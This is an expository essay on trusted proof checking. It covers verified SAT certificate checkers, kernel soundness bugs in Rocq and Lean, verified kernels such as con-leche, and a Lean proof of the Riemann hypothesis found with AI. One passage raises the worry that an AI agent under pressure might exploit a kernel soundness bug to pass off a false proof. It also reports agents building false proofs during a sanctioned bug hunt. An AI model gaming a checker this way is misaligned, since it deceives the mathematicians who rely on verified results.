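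Heule (2017), in *Schur Number Five*, proved that S(5) = 160. Solving took just over 14 processor-years, spread over 10,330,615 cubes. The proof filled 0.88 petabytes in compressed DRAT and 2.18 petabytes in compressed LRAT. It had three parts:

- a 35-megabyte proof that the colours are interchangeable, so the solver could fix their order
- a refutation of every cube, which made up almost all of the two petabytes
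- a 3-gigabyte proof that the cubes cover every possible colouring.

Heule checked the LRAT version with a program verified in ACL2. Converting the proof to LRAT took 20.5 processor-years and checking it took another 15.6, slightly longer than solving the problem. The tools and proof parts were posted online. Verification took much less processor time relative to solving than for the Pythagorean triples, although the two projects used different machines and solver settings.

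### The verified checkers compared

All these checkers come with a proof that they accept only unsatisfiable formulas, but the proofs cover different amounts of the software.

Users of the ACL2 checker trust ACL2 and its Lisp compiler. The Coq checkers rely on extraction, which translates a verified Coq program into OCaml, so their users have to trust the translation and the OCaml compiler. Peter Lammich's GRATchk reads GRAT, another format with hints. It is verified in Isabelle and uses Isabelle's code generator.

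Cruz-Filipe and colleagues report that the Coq program took 8 minutes and 25 seconds to check the proof that justified simplifying the Pythagorean formula, while the ACL2 program took less than 9 seconds. Only about 15 seconds of the difference came from an extra test that the ACL2 program did not yet have.

The earlier Coq checker's speed depended heavily on its data structures. With a limit of 20,000 seconds per problem, it failed to finish 20 of the 280 competition problems. When its developers replaced Coq's verified sets with OCaml's own, it finished all 280 in less than half the time it had previously taken for 260. The faster version adds OCaml's set library to the trusted base.

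Tan, Heule and Myreen (2021), in *cake_lpr*, went further by using the verified CakeML compiler to prove their checker correct down to its machine code. This removes both the code translation and the compiler from the trusted base. They proved that if the program prints that it has verified a formula as unsatisfiable, the formula in the input file is unsatisfiable. The theorem assumes that the processor and file system behave as modelled, and it does not rule out the program running out of memory. The program also accepts LPR, a format with a more powerful kind of step that can make proofs shorter.

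Szeider timed several checkers on the same certificates, which prove results about colouring networks. The times below are processor times:

| Checker | What the correctness proof covers | 276-megabyte certificate | Memory | 58.7-gigabyte certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lrat-check | No proof | 2.8 seconds | 0.04 GB | 11 minutes |
| lrat_isa, by Lammich | Program down to LLVM code, which a compiler turns into machine code | 0.7 seconds | 0.03 GB | not tested |
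| cake_lpr | Machine code | 8.3 seconds | 8.9 GB | 43 minutes |
| Lean's checker, with Szeider's tool | Lean program, before compilation | 13.1 seconds | 1.6 GB | 52 minutes |

A SAT proof checker can now be verified without being slow. The fastest program in the table is verified, though it had the advantage of reading a compact binary version of the certificate, and it does not support RAT steps. Philipp also reports that an AI-written verified checker matched the fastest unverified one on a single thread and beat it on eight.

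Mathlib has a command that turns an LRAT certificate into an ordinary Lean proof, so that the kernel replays each step. In Szeider's tests, the command ran out of memory on a 63-megabyte certificate. The compressed Schur proof is more than 30 million times as large.

### SAT proofs inside Lean: bv_decide

Lean's bv_decide tactic uses a SAT solver to prove statements about fixed-size binary numbers, such as x + y = y + x for 64-bit integers. It works as follows:

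1. Translate the opposite of the statement into clauses, with variables for the individual bits.
2. Run a SAT solver, which should answer "unsatisfiable" and produce an LRAT certificate.
3. Run a checker on the certificate as compiled code.
4. If the checker returns "true", record that result as an axiom and derive the original statement from it.

The checker is a Lean program, and Lean's kernel has checked a proof that it is sound. The translation into clauses has a proof too. As with native_decide, users still have to trust Lean's compiler and runtime.

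In the discussion that Breitner started, Kim Morrison suggested a note telling users that they are trusting "bv_decide's verification code". The warning is fair, though the risk lies mainly in how the code runs, since its logic has been proved correct. A related tool, lean-smt, has the kernel evaluate its check instead, which avoids relying on the axiom and the compiler but gives up the speed of compiled code.

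### From mathematics to clauses and back

A verified checker proves that a particular list of clauses is unsatisfiable. To get a theorem about Pythagorean triples, someone also has to show that the clauses describe the problem and that the million separate results combine into a single result.

Heule and colleagues generated their clauses with 19 lines of C, and generating the Schur formula took about a dozen. These programs are short enough to check by eye, but most users of SAT solvers add extra clauses to speed up the search, and those are easier to get wrong.

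Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2017), in *Formally Proving the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Conjecture*, identified three steps that still depended on informal arguments:

- The original question is about all whole numbers, while the formula stops at 7,825.
- Nobody had proved the C program correct.
- Combining the results for the cubes involved files too large to handle by hand.

They did not suspect an error in any of these, but they replaced all three with Coq proofs. They stated the original problem in Coq, wrote a function that generates the formula for any upper limit, and proved that if any of these formulas is unsatisfiable, no suitable division of the whole numbers exists. They also proved that ignoring the 2,136 triples is safe.

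The theorem about cubes has two conditions. Every cube must be impossible, and the cubes must cover every combination of values. SAT tools can check the coverage too. Suppose the cubes are "a", "not a and b" and "not a and not b". Values that fall outside all three would have to satisfy these clauses:

- not a
- a or not b
- a or b

The first requires *a* to be false, and the other two then require *b* to be both false and true. No assignment satisfies all three, so the cubes cover every assignment. The Pythagorean proof therefore consists of a million refutations of cubes and one refutation showing that the cubes cover every assignment. The project page, *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, lists all 1,000,001.

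The files were too large for Coq to run the whole check itself, so Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp had to use extracted programs. A person still has to confirm that these programs received matching inputs.

In the Schur proof, ACL2 returned each formula as it had read it, and the standard Unix tool diff compared it with the original file. Another Unix tool, cat, joined the results for all ten million cubes into a single formula for the coverage check. Both tools are simple and widely used, but neither was part of the verified software. Tan, Heule and Myreen, in *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML*, later designed a proof format that lets cake_lpr check parts of one large proof separately.

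Philipp's team deliberately introduced errors into an early version of their verified checker. One altered version still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. The correctness proof had covered the checker's decision but not the code that reported it, so the team extended the proof to cover the choice of message.

Many new results still use unverified tools. *Erdős-Gyárfás Balanced Five-Colorings* (2026) relies on drat-trim to check its refutations and on a second, independently written encoder to confirm that the clauses are right. Neither program has been formally verified, and drat-trim is the checker that misreads −010 as −8. A second encoder protects well against programming mistakes but may not catch a misunderstanding that both encoders share.

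### Checking while the solver runs

If a checker reads a proof as the solver writes it, the proof file doesn't need to be stored. Marijn Heule and Manfred Scheucher used this method to prove that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. According to *Happy Ending* (2024), the solver CaDiCaL sent its LRAT proof directly to the checker cake_lpr, which added little to the running time.

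Bernardo Subercaseaux and colleagues then proved in Lean that the clauses describe the geometric problem correctly. They ran the solvers again and recorded cake_lpr's verdicts in Lean as an axiom. Szeider points out that no proof connects the verdicts to that axiom. The connection depends on the code that writes the axiom, and an error in that code could undo the benefit of a checker verified down to machine code.

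Szeider's tool, lrat-catcher, makes this connection inside Lean. It runs Lean's own LRAT checker on a stream from the solver, one block at a time. A Lean theorem guarantees that if the check succeeds, the formula named in the theorem is unsatisfiable, whatever the stream contained. When Szeider cut off one stream, corrupted another and killed the program producing a third, Lean rejected all three.

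Users of the tool must also trust 171 lines of code that read the stream, as well as Lean's compiler and runtime. Users of cake_lpr don't have to trust a compiler, but they do have to trust the code that links its verdict to the theorem. Lean's compiler is probably safer to trust, because many other projects use it and only one uses the linking code.

Streaming also limits memory use. In one 491-gigabyte certificate, the solver never had more than 0.2% of its added clauses in use at once. Regularly clearing the space left by deleted clauses cut the tool's memory use from 23 to 3.7 gigabytes but increased processor time by 45%. For the 58.7-gigabyte certificate, solving took 294 minutes alone and 347 minutes with the check running alongside.

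Szeider's largest test repeated the hexagon computation. It produced 174 terabytes of certificates for 312,418 cubes, and every check succeeded without writing any certificate to disk. But Szeider does not claim the result as a Lean theorem, because an early version of the tool used the same name for every stream, so the axioms contradicted one another about what that stream contained. The current version gives each stream its own name, but repairing the hexagon result would require solving all the cubes again.

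Some smaller problems have been formalised in Lean from the mathematical statement through to the final theorem. The largest of these concerns red and blue colourings of the numbers from 1 to n. Szeider proved that 312 is the smallest n for which every colouring contains either 3 evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones, confirming a value Tanbir Ahmed had computed in 2010. The encoding and its correctness proof are both in Lean. The final theorem depends on 914,425 axioms, each recording one run of compiled code, but their number matters less than it seems because they all rely on the same compiler and runtime.

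| Result | Size of proof | Cubes | Checker | What was kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, 2016 | Almost 200 TB; 389 TB with hints in the repeat | 1 million | drat-trim, unverified; then a verified checker extracted from Coq | 68 GB of cube files, with a dead link by 2026 |
| Schur number five, 2017 | 2.18 PB, compressed | 10.3 million | Verified ACL2 checker | Tools and proof parts online |
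| Empty hexagon, 2024 | 174 TB in Szeider's repeat | 312,418 in the repeat | cake_lpr, verified; Lean's verified checker in the repeat | No certificates |
| Red and blue numbers up to 312, 2026 | 25.9 TB | 909,558 | Lean's verified checker, as compiled code | No certificates |

Without the certificates, a sceptic has to rerun the solver as well as the checker. For the colouring result, solving took 4,045 processor-hours and checking took 1,087, so regenerating the certificates would take about four fifths of the processor time.

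## Whether fast evaluation weakens the case for a small kernel

The de Bruijn criterion is meant to let sceptics write their own checker. Bytecode machines, native compilation and built-in arithmetic make this harder, and people disagree about how much that matters.

### What a sceptic loses

Suppose a sceptic writes a minimal checker for Coq proofs and runs it on the Four Color Theorem. Judging by the timings of Coq's own engines, a checker as slow as lazy conversion would need roughly four to six days for the main computation, which takes 35 minutes in native code, if it did not run out of memory. That is tolerable, but at the same ratios, a calculation that takes a month in native code would take 15 to 20 years with lazy conversion, so the sceptic would have to write a fast evaluator too.

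The stored proof is little help because it omits the computation. If the sceptic's checker gets "false" where Coq got "true", the file doesn't show where the two calculations diverged.

Fast evaluators are also hard to check by reading, because many of their faults have nothing to do with logic. For years, Coq's bytecode machine could confuse the constructors of a data type that had more than 256 of them. A byte can hold 256 different values, so this looks like a storage mistake, which a reader who knew the logic perfectly could still miss.

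### Three replies

One reply relies on Gonthier's point that P(2 + 2) and P(4) are the same statement in Coq's logic. Every correct checker therefore needs some evaluator, and a faster one does not change which statements are theorems. This justifies having an evaluator in the kernel, but not a compiler, because the de Bruijn criterion concerns the size of the program and a slow evaluator can be much shorter than a fast one.

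Another reply is that many people use these evaluators for unrelated work and would notice mistakes. Users do find common mistakes this way, but rare ones can last a long time. According to the Coq developers' public list of critical bugs, a fault that could corrupt memory stayed in the bytecode machine from version 8.1 to version 8.12. An error in one of the rules of the logic also lasted for years. It entered Coq in May 2006, and the general fix came in August 2019.

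A sceptic can also recheck a random sample with a slow evaluator. The Busy Beaver proof covers 181,385,789 machines, and the sceptic might rerun the calculation for 1,000 of them. If a fault in the fast evaluator had made 1% of the results wrong, the sample would include at least one wrong result with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is more than 99.99%. If only one result were wrong, the chance of finding it would be about 1 in 181,000. Sampling is good at catching common faults, but one wrong case is enough to make a theorem about all the machines false. Sampling also works only for calculations that split into small pieces.

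### Labels and traces

Some designers accept fast evaluation but label each use of it, as Lean's native_decide does with its axioms.

Labels help only if the system keeps track of them, and three entries on Coq's list describe cases where it did not. VulnCheck, a company that publishes security advisories, describes one. A user could prove a contradiction with one of the kernel's checks turned off, then use a module to lose the record that the check was off. The command that lists a theorem's assumptions then reported none. Coq's separate checker, coqchk, rejects the files in all three cases.

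The other compromise, which SAT solvers already use, is to record every step of the calculation in a trace that a simple checker can replay. If native code runs 100 million steps a second and each step needs 10 bytes, a trace of the main Four Color computation would fill about 2 terabytes, a hundredth of the size of the Pythagorean triples proof.

A recent attempt to justify every step of ordinary Lean proofs was less successful. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a prototype that Breitner began with Claude in July 2026. It was a modified version of nanoda, the independent Lean checker, containing a small LCF-style kernel for set theory. Each time the checker simplified an expression, it also had to prove in set theory that the old and new expressions had the same meaning.

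The prototype could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner abandoned it after a few weeks because it was too slow for practical use. Building the set-theory statements and passing them around took a lot of extra work. Before applying a function to an input, the checker also had to recheck that the input had the right type, which an ordinary checker can take for granted. Breitner calls this extra work a "certification tax".

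The prototype was too slow even on Mathlib, which contains little computation. This is evidence against using full traces for heavy calculations, but it is not conclusive, because much of the time went into translating Lean into set theory. A trace that recorded only conversion steps, as EPFL suggests for Rocq, would avoid that translation.

### Rocq's critical bugs by component

If fast evaluation were the main danger, most serious faults should be in the evaluators. The copy of Coq's list of serious faults that came with version 8.20 has 55 entries, 6 of which had no fix at the time. The table sorts them by the component at fault and shows whether each is listed as affecting coqchk, which has neither the bytecode machine nor native compilation.

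| Component | Faults | Also in coqchk | Not in coqchk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the logic | 15 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Bytecode machine only | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Native compilation only | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Both bytecode and native (two of these also in lazy conversion) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Lazy conversion only | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Modules | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Other | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 55 | 11 | 27 | 17 |

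Most faults in the rules of the logic involve one of two safeguards:

- **Termination.** Every recursive function has to finish. If Coq accepted a function with f(0) = f(0) + 1, subtracting f(0) from both sides would give 0 = 1. A part of the kernel called the guard checker rejects such functions.
- **Universes.** Coq arranges types in levels, called universes, so that no type can contain itself. Without these levels, a relative of Russell's paradox would give a contradiction.

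Modules are packages of definitions with a declared interface. Several of the module faults let a definition lose its universe conditions when it passed through an interface. "Other" includes conflicts between library axioms, errors in loading files and the wrong descriptions of floating-point operations.

The two fast engines account for 20 of the 55 faults, or 36%. A broader count of speed features would add four faults connected with built-in types and an invalid optimization in lazy conversion that Gonthier found, for a total of 25, or 45%. The rules of the logic and the modules account for 23, or 42%, including one of the four faults with built-in types. Fast evaluation therefore accounts for many of the faults, but 35 would remain without the two engines.

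The coqchk columns show a clearer difference. The list marks 19 of the 20 fast-engine faults as absent from coqchk. One of those 19 entries is doubtful, because the multiplication fault on 32-bit computers also affected lazy conversion, which coqchk uses. For faults in the rules of the logic, the list is clear in only six cases, and coqchk had the same fault in four of them. Rechecking with a slower program protects well against a faulty fast engine, but less well against a mistake in the rules that both programs apply.

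Later advisories add four faults that are not on this copy of the list:

- VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* describes a guard checker that overlooked some calls between functions defined together.
- Red Hat (2026) records a case in which a function could escape the guard checker by passing itself to another function.
- VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* concerns information about a data type that the guard checker failed to recheck after a change.
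- OSV's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* reports that universe checks could stay off after the end of a module that had turned them off.

None of the four involves fast evaluation. Three are in the guard checker, which Isabelle's kernel does not need. Isabelle constructs recursive functions outside the kernel, as it does inductive types, though Paulson calls this work particularly tedious.

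### Lean bug #14576

Lean's kernel has no bytecode machine or native compilation, so its record is a useful comparison. The bug behind the false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture was in the kernel's support for nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles these types by building a simpler auxiliary type. When it did this, it dropped parameters that the data did not use and did not check them first, so an invalid expression there could go undetected.

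On July 28, 2026, three days after Kumar published the proof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour, and version 4.32.2 was released the same day. According to its release notes (Lean, 2026), the bug could let a false proof get past comparator, the tool Lean recommends for untrusted proofs.

Nanoda did check the dropped parameters, but it had an unrelated fault in its check on expressions that extract one field from a record. The proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the spot that Lean's kernel never examined. De Moura reports that Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's fault. Breitner's explanation was that AI models strong enough to find Lean's bug had recently become available.

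Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was ported from the official code. To fix the bug, the kernel now checks the types of the dropped parameters, and a later change makes it confirm that they behave as parameters.

De Moura rejected a proposal to restrict the programming features that Kumar's proof used to send its definitions directly to the kernel. An attacker could bypass any such restriction by writing compiled files or changing memory, so the kernel itself has to reject bad definitions.

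### The bug hunt of August 2026

Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more faults, using an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. De Moura published a first postmortem on August 1 and another, on the bug hunt, on August 24. Lean's release notes from July to September 2026 confirm eight soundness bugs, including two from before the hunt:

| Fault | Version with the fix | Type of fault | Effect on nanoda |
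|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check on definitions whose contents are hidden | 4.32.1 | Logic | Not stated |
| Unchecked parameters in nested inductive types (#14576) | 4.32.2 | Logic | Did not share it, but an older version had a separate fault |
| Gap in the module system | 4.33 | Modules | Caught it |
| Failure to recognize some universe levels | 4.33 | Logic | Caught it |
| Clash with internal names for nested inductive types | 4.33 | Logic | Caught it |
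| Wrong use of stored equality results | 4.34 | Speed | Caught it |
| Missing check on what counts as a proposition | 4.34 | Logic | Accepted the false proof |
| Overflow in a memory-management counter | 4.34 | Runtime | Not affected |

Patrick Hulin found the first of these with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean (2026). The notes for version 4.33 (Lean, 2026) also list one possible soundness bug and several changes that only make the kernel more robust. Of the bugs fixed by then, only #14576 and the one about universe levels could get a false proof past comparator.

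Of the eight bugs, only the one about stored equality results clearly came from a speed feature. To avoid repeating work, the kernel stored expressions it had found equal in groups. If it had found that a = b and b = c, it treated a and c as equal without testing them. But the kernel's test can miss equalities, so a direct test of a = c might have failed. Lean (2026) explains that the result of one test could therefore depend on which tests came before it. An OpenAI agent used this to build two different false proofs. The new version stores only the exact pairs it has tested.

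The counter overflow was in the runtime that every Lean program uses, and triggering it required a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Counting it as a speed fault would be hard to justify, and would still make only two out of eight. Version 4.34 also blocks builds with older releases of GMP, the library Lean uses for fast arithmetic, because their bugs could lead to unsound results in rare cases.

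Fast code outside the kernel had problems as well. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a fault in Lean's low-level function for extracting substrings. Lean 4.33.1 displayed a tiny bogus proof as correct. Ilunga says this was not a soundness bug in the kernel, so it is not among the eight.

### What the counts leave out

Lean's kernel had fewer faults from speed features than Rocq's, partly because it has fewer of those features. Both kernels' records are consistent with the idea that complicated code produces faults, whether it serves speed or a richer logic. Rocq has plenty of both kinds of code, while most of Lean's complexity is in its logic.

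The counts also depend on who was looking. Guillaume Melquiond, alone or with others, found 8 of the 20 faults in Rocq's fast engines, and Gaëtan Gilbert had a part in finding 13 others across the system. If Melquiond had worked on modules instead, the table might look quite different. Breitner attributes Lean's spike in 2026, eight bugs in three months, to AI models that had become very good at finding bugs. Other proof assistants had a spike too, so Lean's is not a sign that its kernel suddenly got worse.

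A count also gives every fault the same weight, but a fault in native compilation threatens only proofs that use it, while a fault in the guard checker can affect any development. However, one of Rocq's arithmetic faults gave wrong answers in ordinary use, while several of the logic faults need a specially written plug-in to trigger them. The list also starts with version 8.0, so it omits earlier faults in the logic but covers the bytecode machine's whole history as a released feature.

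Whether anyone is trying to cheat also matters. All three bugs fixed in Lean 4.34 need deliberately constructed input, so an honest mathematician would be very unlikely to trigger them. Some people worry that an AI agent under pressure to produce a proof might look for such a bug instead. Breitner had not yet seen an agent do this without being asked. A checker for AI-written proofs still has to withstand deliberate attacks, and for that purpose a bug that is rarely triggered by accident is as bad as one that is triggered often.

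### What a second kernel adds

Paulson claimed that no independent checker had ever caught a fault that a kernel missed, but there is at least one near-exception. In 2014, Enrico Tassi ran coqchk on the Mathematical Components library and found that Coq had failed to save some universe conditions in its compiled files. According to the list, someone could have exploited this fault by mistake. But Coq's own developers maintain coqchk, so it is not independent in the way that nanoda is.

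The 2026 bugs provide better evidence. The table gives nanoda's result for seven of the eight, and an up-to-date version would have rejected false proofs based on six of those seven. People or AI systems found these bugs first, so Paulson is still right that nanoda did not discover them, but a second kernel is mainly there to reject false proofs.

The exceptions show how much real independence matters. Lean4lean copied the official treatment of inductive types, including its bug. Nanoda is a separate program in another language, but it still accepted the false proof about what counts as a proposition. Using several checkers reduces the risk, but by less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, because they implement the same difficult rules. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, now lists 36 checkers.

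Very large proofs are also hard for independent checkers to handle, even when they contain no heavy computation. De Moura mentions one Lean development of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current method of running external kernels doesn't work at this scale. He wants more compact export files and checkers that recheck only what has changed. Arthur Adjedj is simplifying the official kernel's logic, which should make it easier for a sceptic to write a new checker.

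## Fast checkers that are themselves proved correct

A kernel can be large and fast without becoming less trustworthy if someone proves that it accepts only valid proofs. Some SAT proof checkers, such as cake_lpr, have already been verified this way, but they apply only a few simple rules. A proof assistant's kernel implements a whole logic, so its correctness proof is much harder, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what that proof can establish.

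### The form of the theorem

The theorem has the same form as the one behind a reflective proof: for every input x, if check(x) = true, then x has a certain property. Designers have used two different properties.

One property that can be proved about a checker is that every theorem it accepts follows from the rules of the logic. Such a proof rules out programming mistakes, such as a missing test, but gives no protection if the rules lead to a contradiction.

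The other property is that x has a model, which gives every definition in x a mathematical meaning under which all the theorems in x are true. No model can make a contradiction true, so a checker with this property never accepts a proof of 0 = 1. This protects against mistakes in the rules as well as in the code.

Neither property requires the checker to accept every valid proof, and a program that always returned "false" would have both. The theorem doesn't restrict the checker's methods either, so its programmers can add stored results, parallel threads or built-in arithmetic, provided they extend the proof to cover them. A sceptic has to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, but not the checker's code.

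### Why the proof needs an assumption

If Lean's logic is consistent, Lean cannot prove, without added assumptions, both that a checker never accepts a proof of 0 = 1 and that the checker accepts every valid Lean proof. Together, these results would prove that Lean's logic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

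A stronger system can prove a weaker one consistent. In *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, Carneiro (2026) did this for ZF, the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice. The proof uses only part of Lean's logic, with two universes and the rule that every statement is either true or false.

Lean's full logic has infinitely many universes, and a model of it needs much larger sets. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) builds on earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Carneiro that compares this logic with a stronger set theory, ZFC (ZF plus the axiom of choice) with the added axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes too large for the ordinary operations of set theory to reach from below. Lean's logic is consistent if and only if this set theory is.

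Proving a checker for all of Lean consistent by this route therefore requires an assumption as strong as the consistency of Lean's logic. The proof is still worthwhile because it replaces trust in a complicated program with trust in a short list of axioms that set theorists have studied for decades.

### Milawa, Candle, MetaRocq and lean4lean

Jared Davis built Milawa, a relative of ACL2, around a very simple checker that accepts only elementary steps. A user can replace this checker with a more powerful one after proving that everything the new checker accepts also has a proof in elementary steps. Davis built a chain of checkers this way, each checking the correctness proof of the next. Davis and Magnus Myreen later used HOL4 to prove Milawa sound, down to the machine code that runs it.

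Candle applies the same standard to HOL Light. Its developers wrote the kernel as functions in HOL4 and proved there that it produces only theorems that follow from the rules of higher-order logic. They also proved those rules sound. According to Abrahamsson and colleagues, a tool then translates the functions into CakeML and produces a theorem connecting the new code to the originals. CakeML's verified compiler extends the guarantee to machine code. The guarantee also covers Candle's compute function.

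The MetaRocq project describes Rocq's logic inside Rocq and proves that a type checker follows that description. The proof assumes that every computation in the logic eventually stops. Rocq cannot prove this about its own logic, because doing so would imply that Rocq is consistent. MetaRocq also assumes that the guard checker has certain properties, without verifying a particular guard checker. This is a significant gap, because three of Rocq's four most recent soundness faults were in the guard checker.

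Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean, a kernel for Lean written in Lean itself. Lean is designed for both programming and proving, so a kernel written in it can also be verified in it, though his *Lean4Lean* (2024) acknowledges that a kernel in another language would be more independent. Lean4lean can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel.

Lean4lean's correctness proof has taken years. In August 2026 the consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, the part where lean4lean shared the official kernel's bug. De Moura argues that completing the proof would have exposed the bug. That is likely, because anyone trying to prove that part correct would have noticed the missing check, but the unfinished proof did not protect users from the bug. By December, Breitner had heard rumours that AI had finished the missing theory, but nobody had published it.

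### From checking every step to verifying the checker

Breitner didn't want to wait for lean4lean. His first attempt, the abandoned prototype, justified each step in set theory, so it didn't need a theorem about the whole checker. It had to prove that each simplified expression kept its meaning and that the set an expression stood for was a member of the set for its type.

The prototype was too slow partly because it had to recheck types each time before it applied a function to an input, which is one of the most common steps. Lean's typing rules allow this step only if the first expression is a function and the input has the right type, so an ordinary checker can rely on both conditions. The prototype couldn't, because the set-theory proof recorded only that the result belonged to some set, which doesn't imply either condition.

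The failed prototype produced a tool, lean-inductive-models, which Breitner announced on August 17. The tool builds any Lean inductive type from a few basic ones, such as pairs and natural numbers, and generates ordinary Lean proofs that the type's usual rules hold. Breitner calls the prototype a crucial step towards his next checker, con-leche, because it led to this tool.

### Con-leche and con-ron

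Con-leche is a kernel written in Lean, with a proof that every environment it accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is all the definitions, axioms and theorems that a kernel has accepted so far. The proof follows Carneiro's model of Lean's logic and assumes that the set theory behind that model is consistent. According to de Moura, Anthropic's Claude models wrote the program and the proof "under heavy supervision" by Breitner.

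This theorem is of the stronger kind because it rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm and also resolves doubts about Lean's rules, including the rules for nested inductive types.

The verified checker con-leche executes 31% fewer processor instructions on the whole of Mathlib than the official kernel, which is written in C++ and has no proof of correctness. Con-leche can also divide the work among several threads, while the official kernel uses one. Instruction counts do not measure running time, but the comparison shows that a verified checker need not be slower than an unverified one.

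The proof covers con-leche as a Lean program, not the machine code that Lean's compiler produces from it. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into con-ron, a program in Rust, which has a separate compiler and runtime. A tool called Aeneas made it possible to prove in Lean that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. Aeneas turns a Rust program into ordinary mathematical functions, so the person writing the proof does not have to reason about memory (Ho and Protzenko 2022, *Aeneas*). It works only for programs that avoid certain features, including Rust's "unsafe" code.

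A verified kernel needs maintenance whenever the logic changes. As Adjedj simplifies Lean's rules, Breitner has to make the same changes in con-leche and repair its proof. This extra work also checks the changes, because Breitner could not repair the proof if one of them introduced a contradiction.

### The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that all the points where the zeta function equals zero have real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If true, it would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

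On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean without a single comment. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) counts 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge also had a draft in ordinary prose, but he did not publish it because it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and nobody could have refereed the proof by reading either version.

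Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the checks from that day. The export file, a complete low-level record of the proof, took up 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 gigabytes compressed. These were the results at 22:05 UTC:

| Checker | What it read | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| con-leche, latest development version | Export file | Accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
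| nanoda | Export file | Accepted | 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Export file | Declined | Not given |
| lean4lean | Compiled files, one module at a time | Accepted, five modules only with a higher step limit | Not given |
| Official kernel | Compiled files, one module at a time | Accepted | Not given |
| Official kernel, standard and hardened versions | Export file | Still running | One thread each |

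Con-leche used fewer threads than nanoda and finished 8.5 times as fast. If every thread was busy throughout, con-leche used about 3.5 processor-hours and nanoda about 37.

If the official kernel needed as many extra instructions here as it does on Mathlib, and instructions took equally long in both programs, it should have finished in about five hours on one thread. But Maier reports that it still had no verdict on the morning of November 22, more than a day after nanoda had finished. The Mathlib comparison therefore seems a poor guide to this proof, unless something interrupted or delayed the runs.

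The sources disagree about this check. The joint statement in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on November 21, lists the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export. Someone else's run may have finished earlier, or the statement may have referred to the module-by-module check, which uses the same kernel but reads Lean's compiled files. Hanson's malformed number got past two checking tools through compiled files. An export is plain text and contains no such objects.

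The supplied versions of con-leche and con-ron refused the proof because they did not support one of its data types, so their refusals were not evidence against it. The unsupported type was a reflexive inductive type, such as a tree in which each node has a branch for every whole number, stored as a function from numbers to smaller trees. A checker can decline any proof without violating the soundness theorem, so leaving out a difficult feature is safe. Because of this omission, the successful check used a newer version than the one in Lean 4.36.0, which Lean (2026) had released only four days before the proof appeared. By November 22, con-ron had accepted the proof too.

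Lean4lean initially failed on five of the 175,187 modules, for a different reason. Their proofs used the command "decide +kernel", which has the kernel run a program to settle a statement. Lean4lean stops after a set number of steps, and these calculations exceeded the limit. All five modules passed once Sutherland raised it. Although the proof is mostly logical argument, the few modules that caused trouble involved heavy computation.

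The independent checks mattered more than usual because the proof was built with Lean 4.33.1, an August release whose kernel still had the three soundness bugs that version 4.34 fixed. Nanoda had shared one of those bugs, but Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have it. Some of Alpöge's code also used tactics that skip the checks Lean usually runs before a proof reaches the kernel. Con-leche's theorem covers every possible input, so the checker's verdict does not depend on whether anyone has found the bug that a proof might exploit.

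Con-leche also compared the theorem with a separate file that contained Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis and no proof. The two matched, as did four related theorems. Lean's comparator tool also confirmed the match for the Riemann hypothesis. On November 21, the two communities certified the proof as correct, using the four tests that Xena had proposed nine days earlier: the statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid.

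### What a reader still has to trust

Con-leche's theorem is about the program as Lean's logic describes it, but the computer runs compiled code that uses C libraries for large numbers. The memory-counter bug in Lean's runtime shows how the two could differ. An attacker needed at least 18 gigabytes of free memory to exploit it, and con-leche used about 50 gigabytes for the Riemann check. Sutherland built con-leche with Lean 4.36.0, which already had the fix, but another bug of this kind could exist.

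Con-ron makes such a bug less dangerous, because Lean's runtime and Rust's are unlikely to share the same fault. However, it relies on con-leche's theorem and on Aeneas to translate the Rust code faithfully. Running both checkers therefore protects well against a compiler fault but not against a mistake in the theorem.

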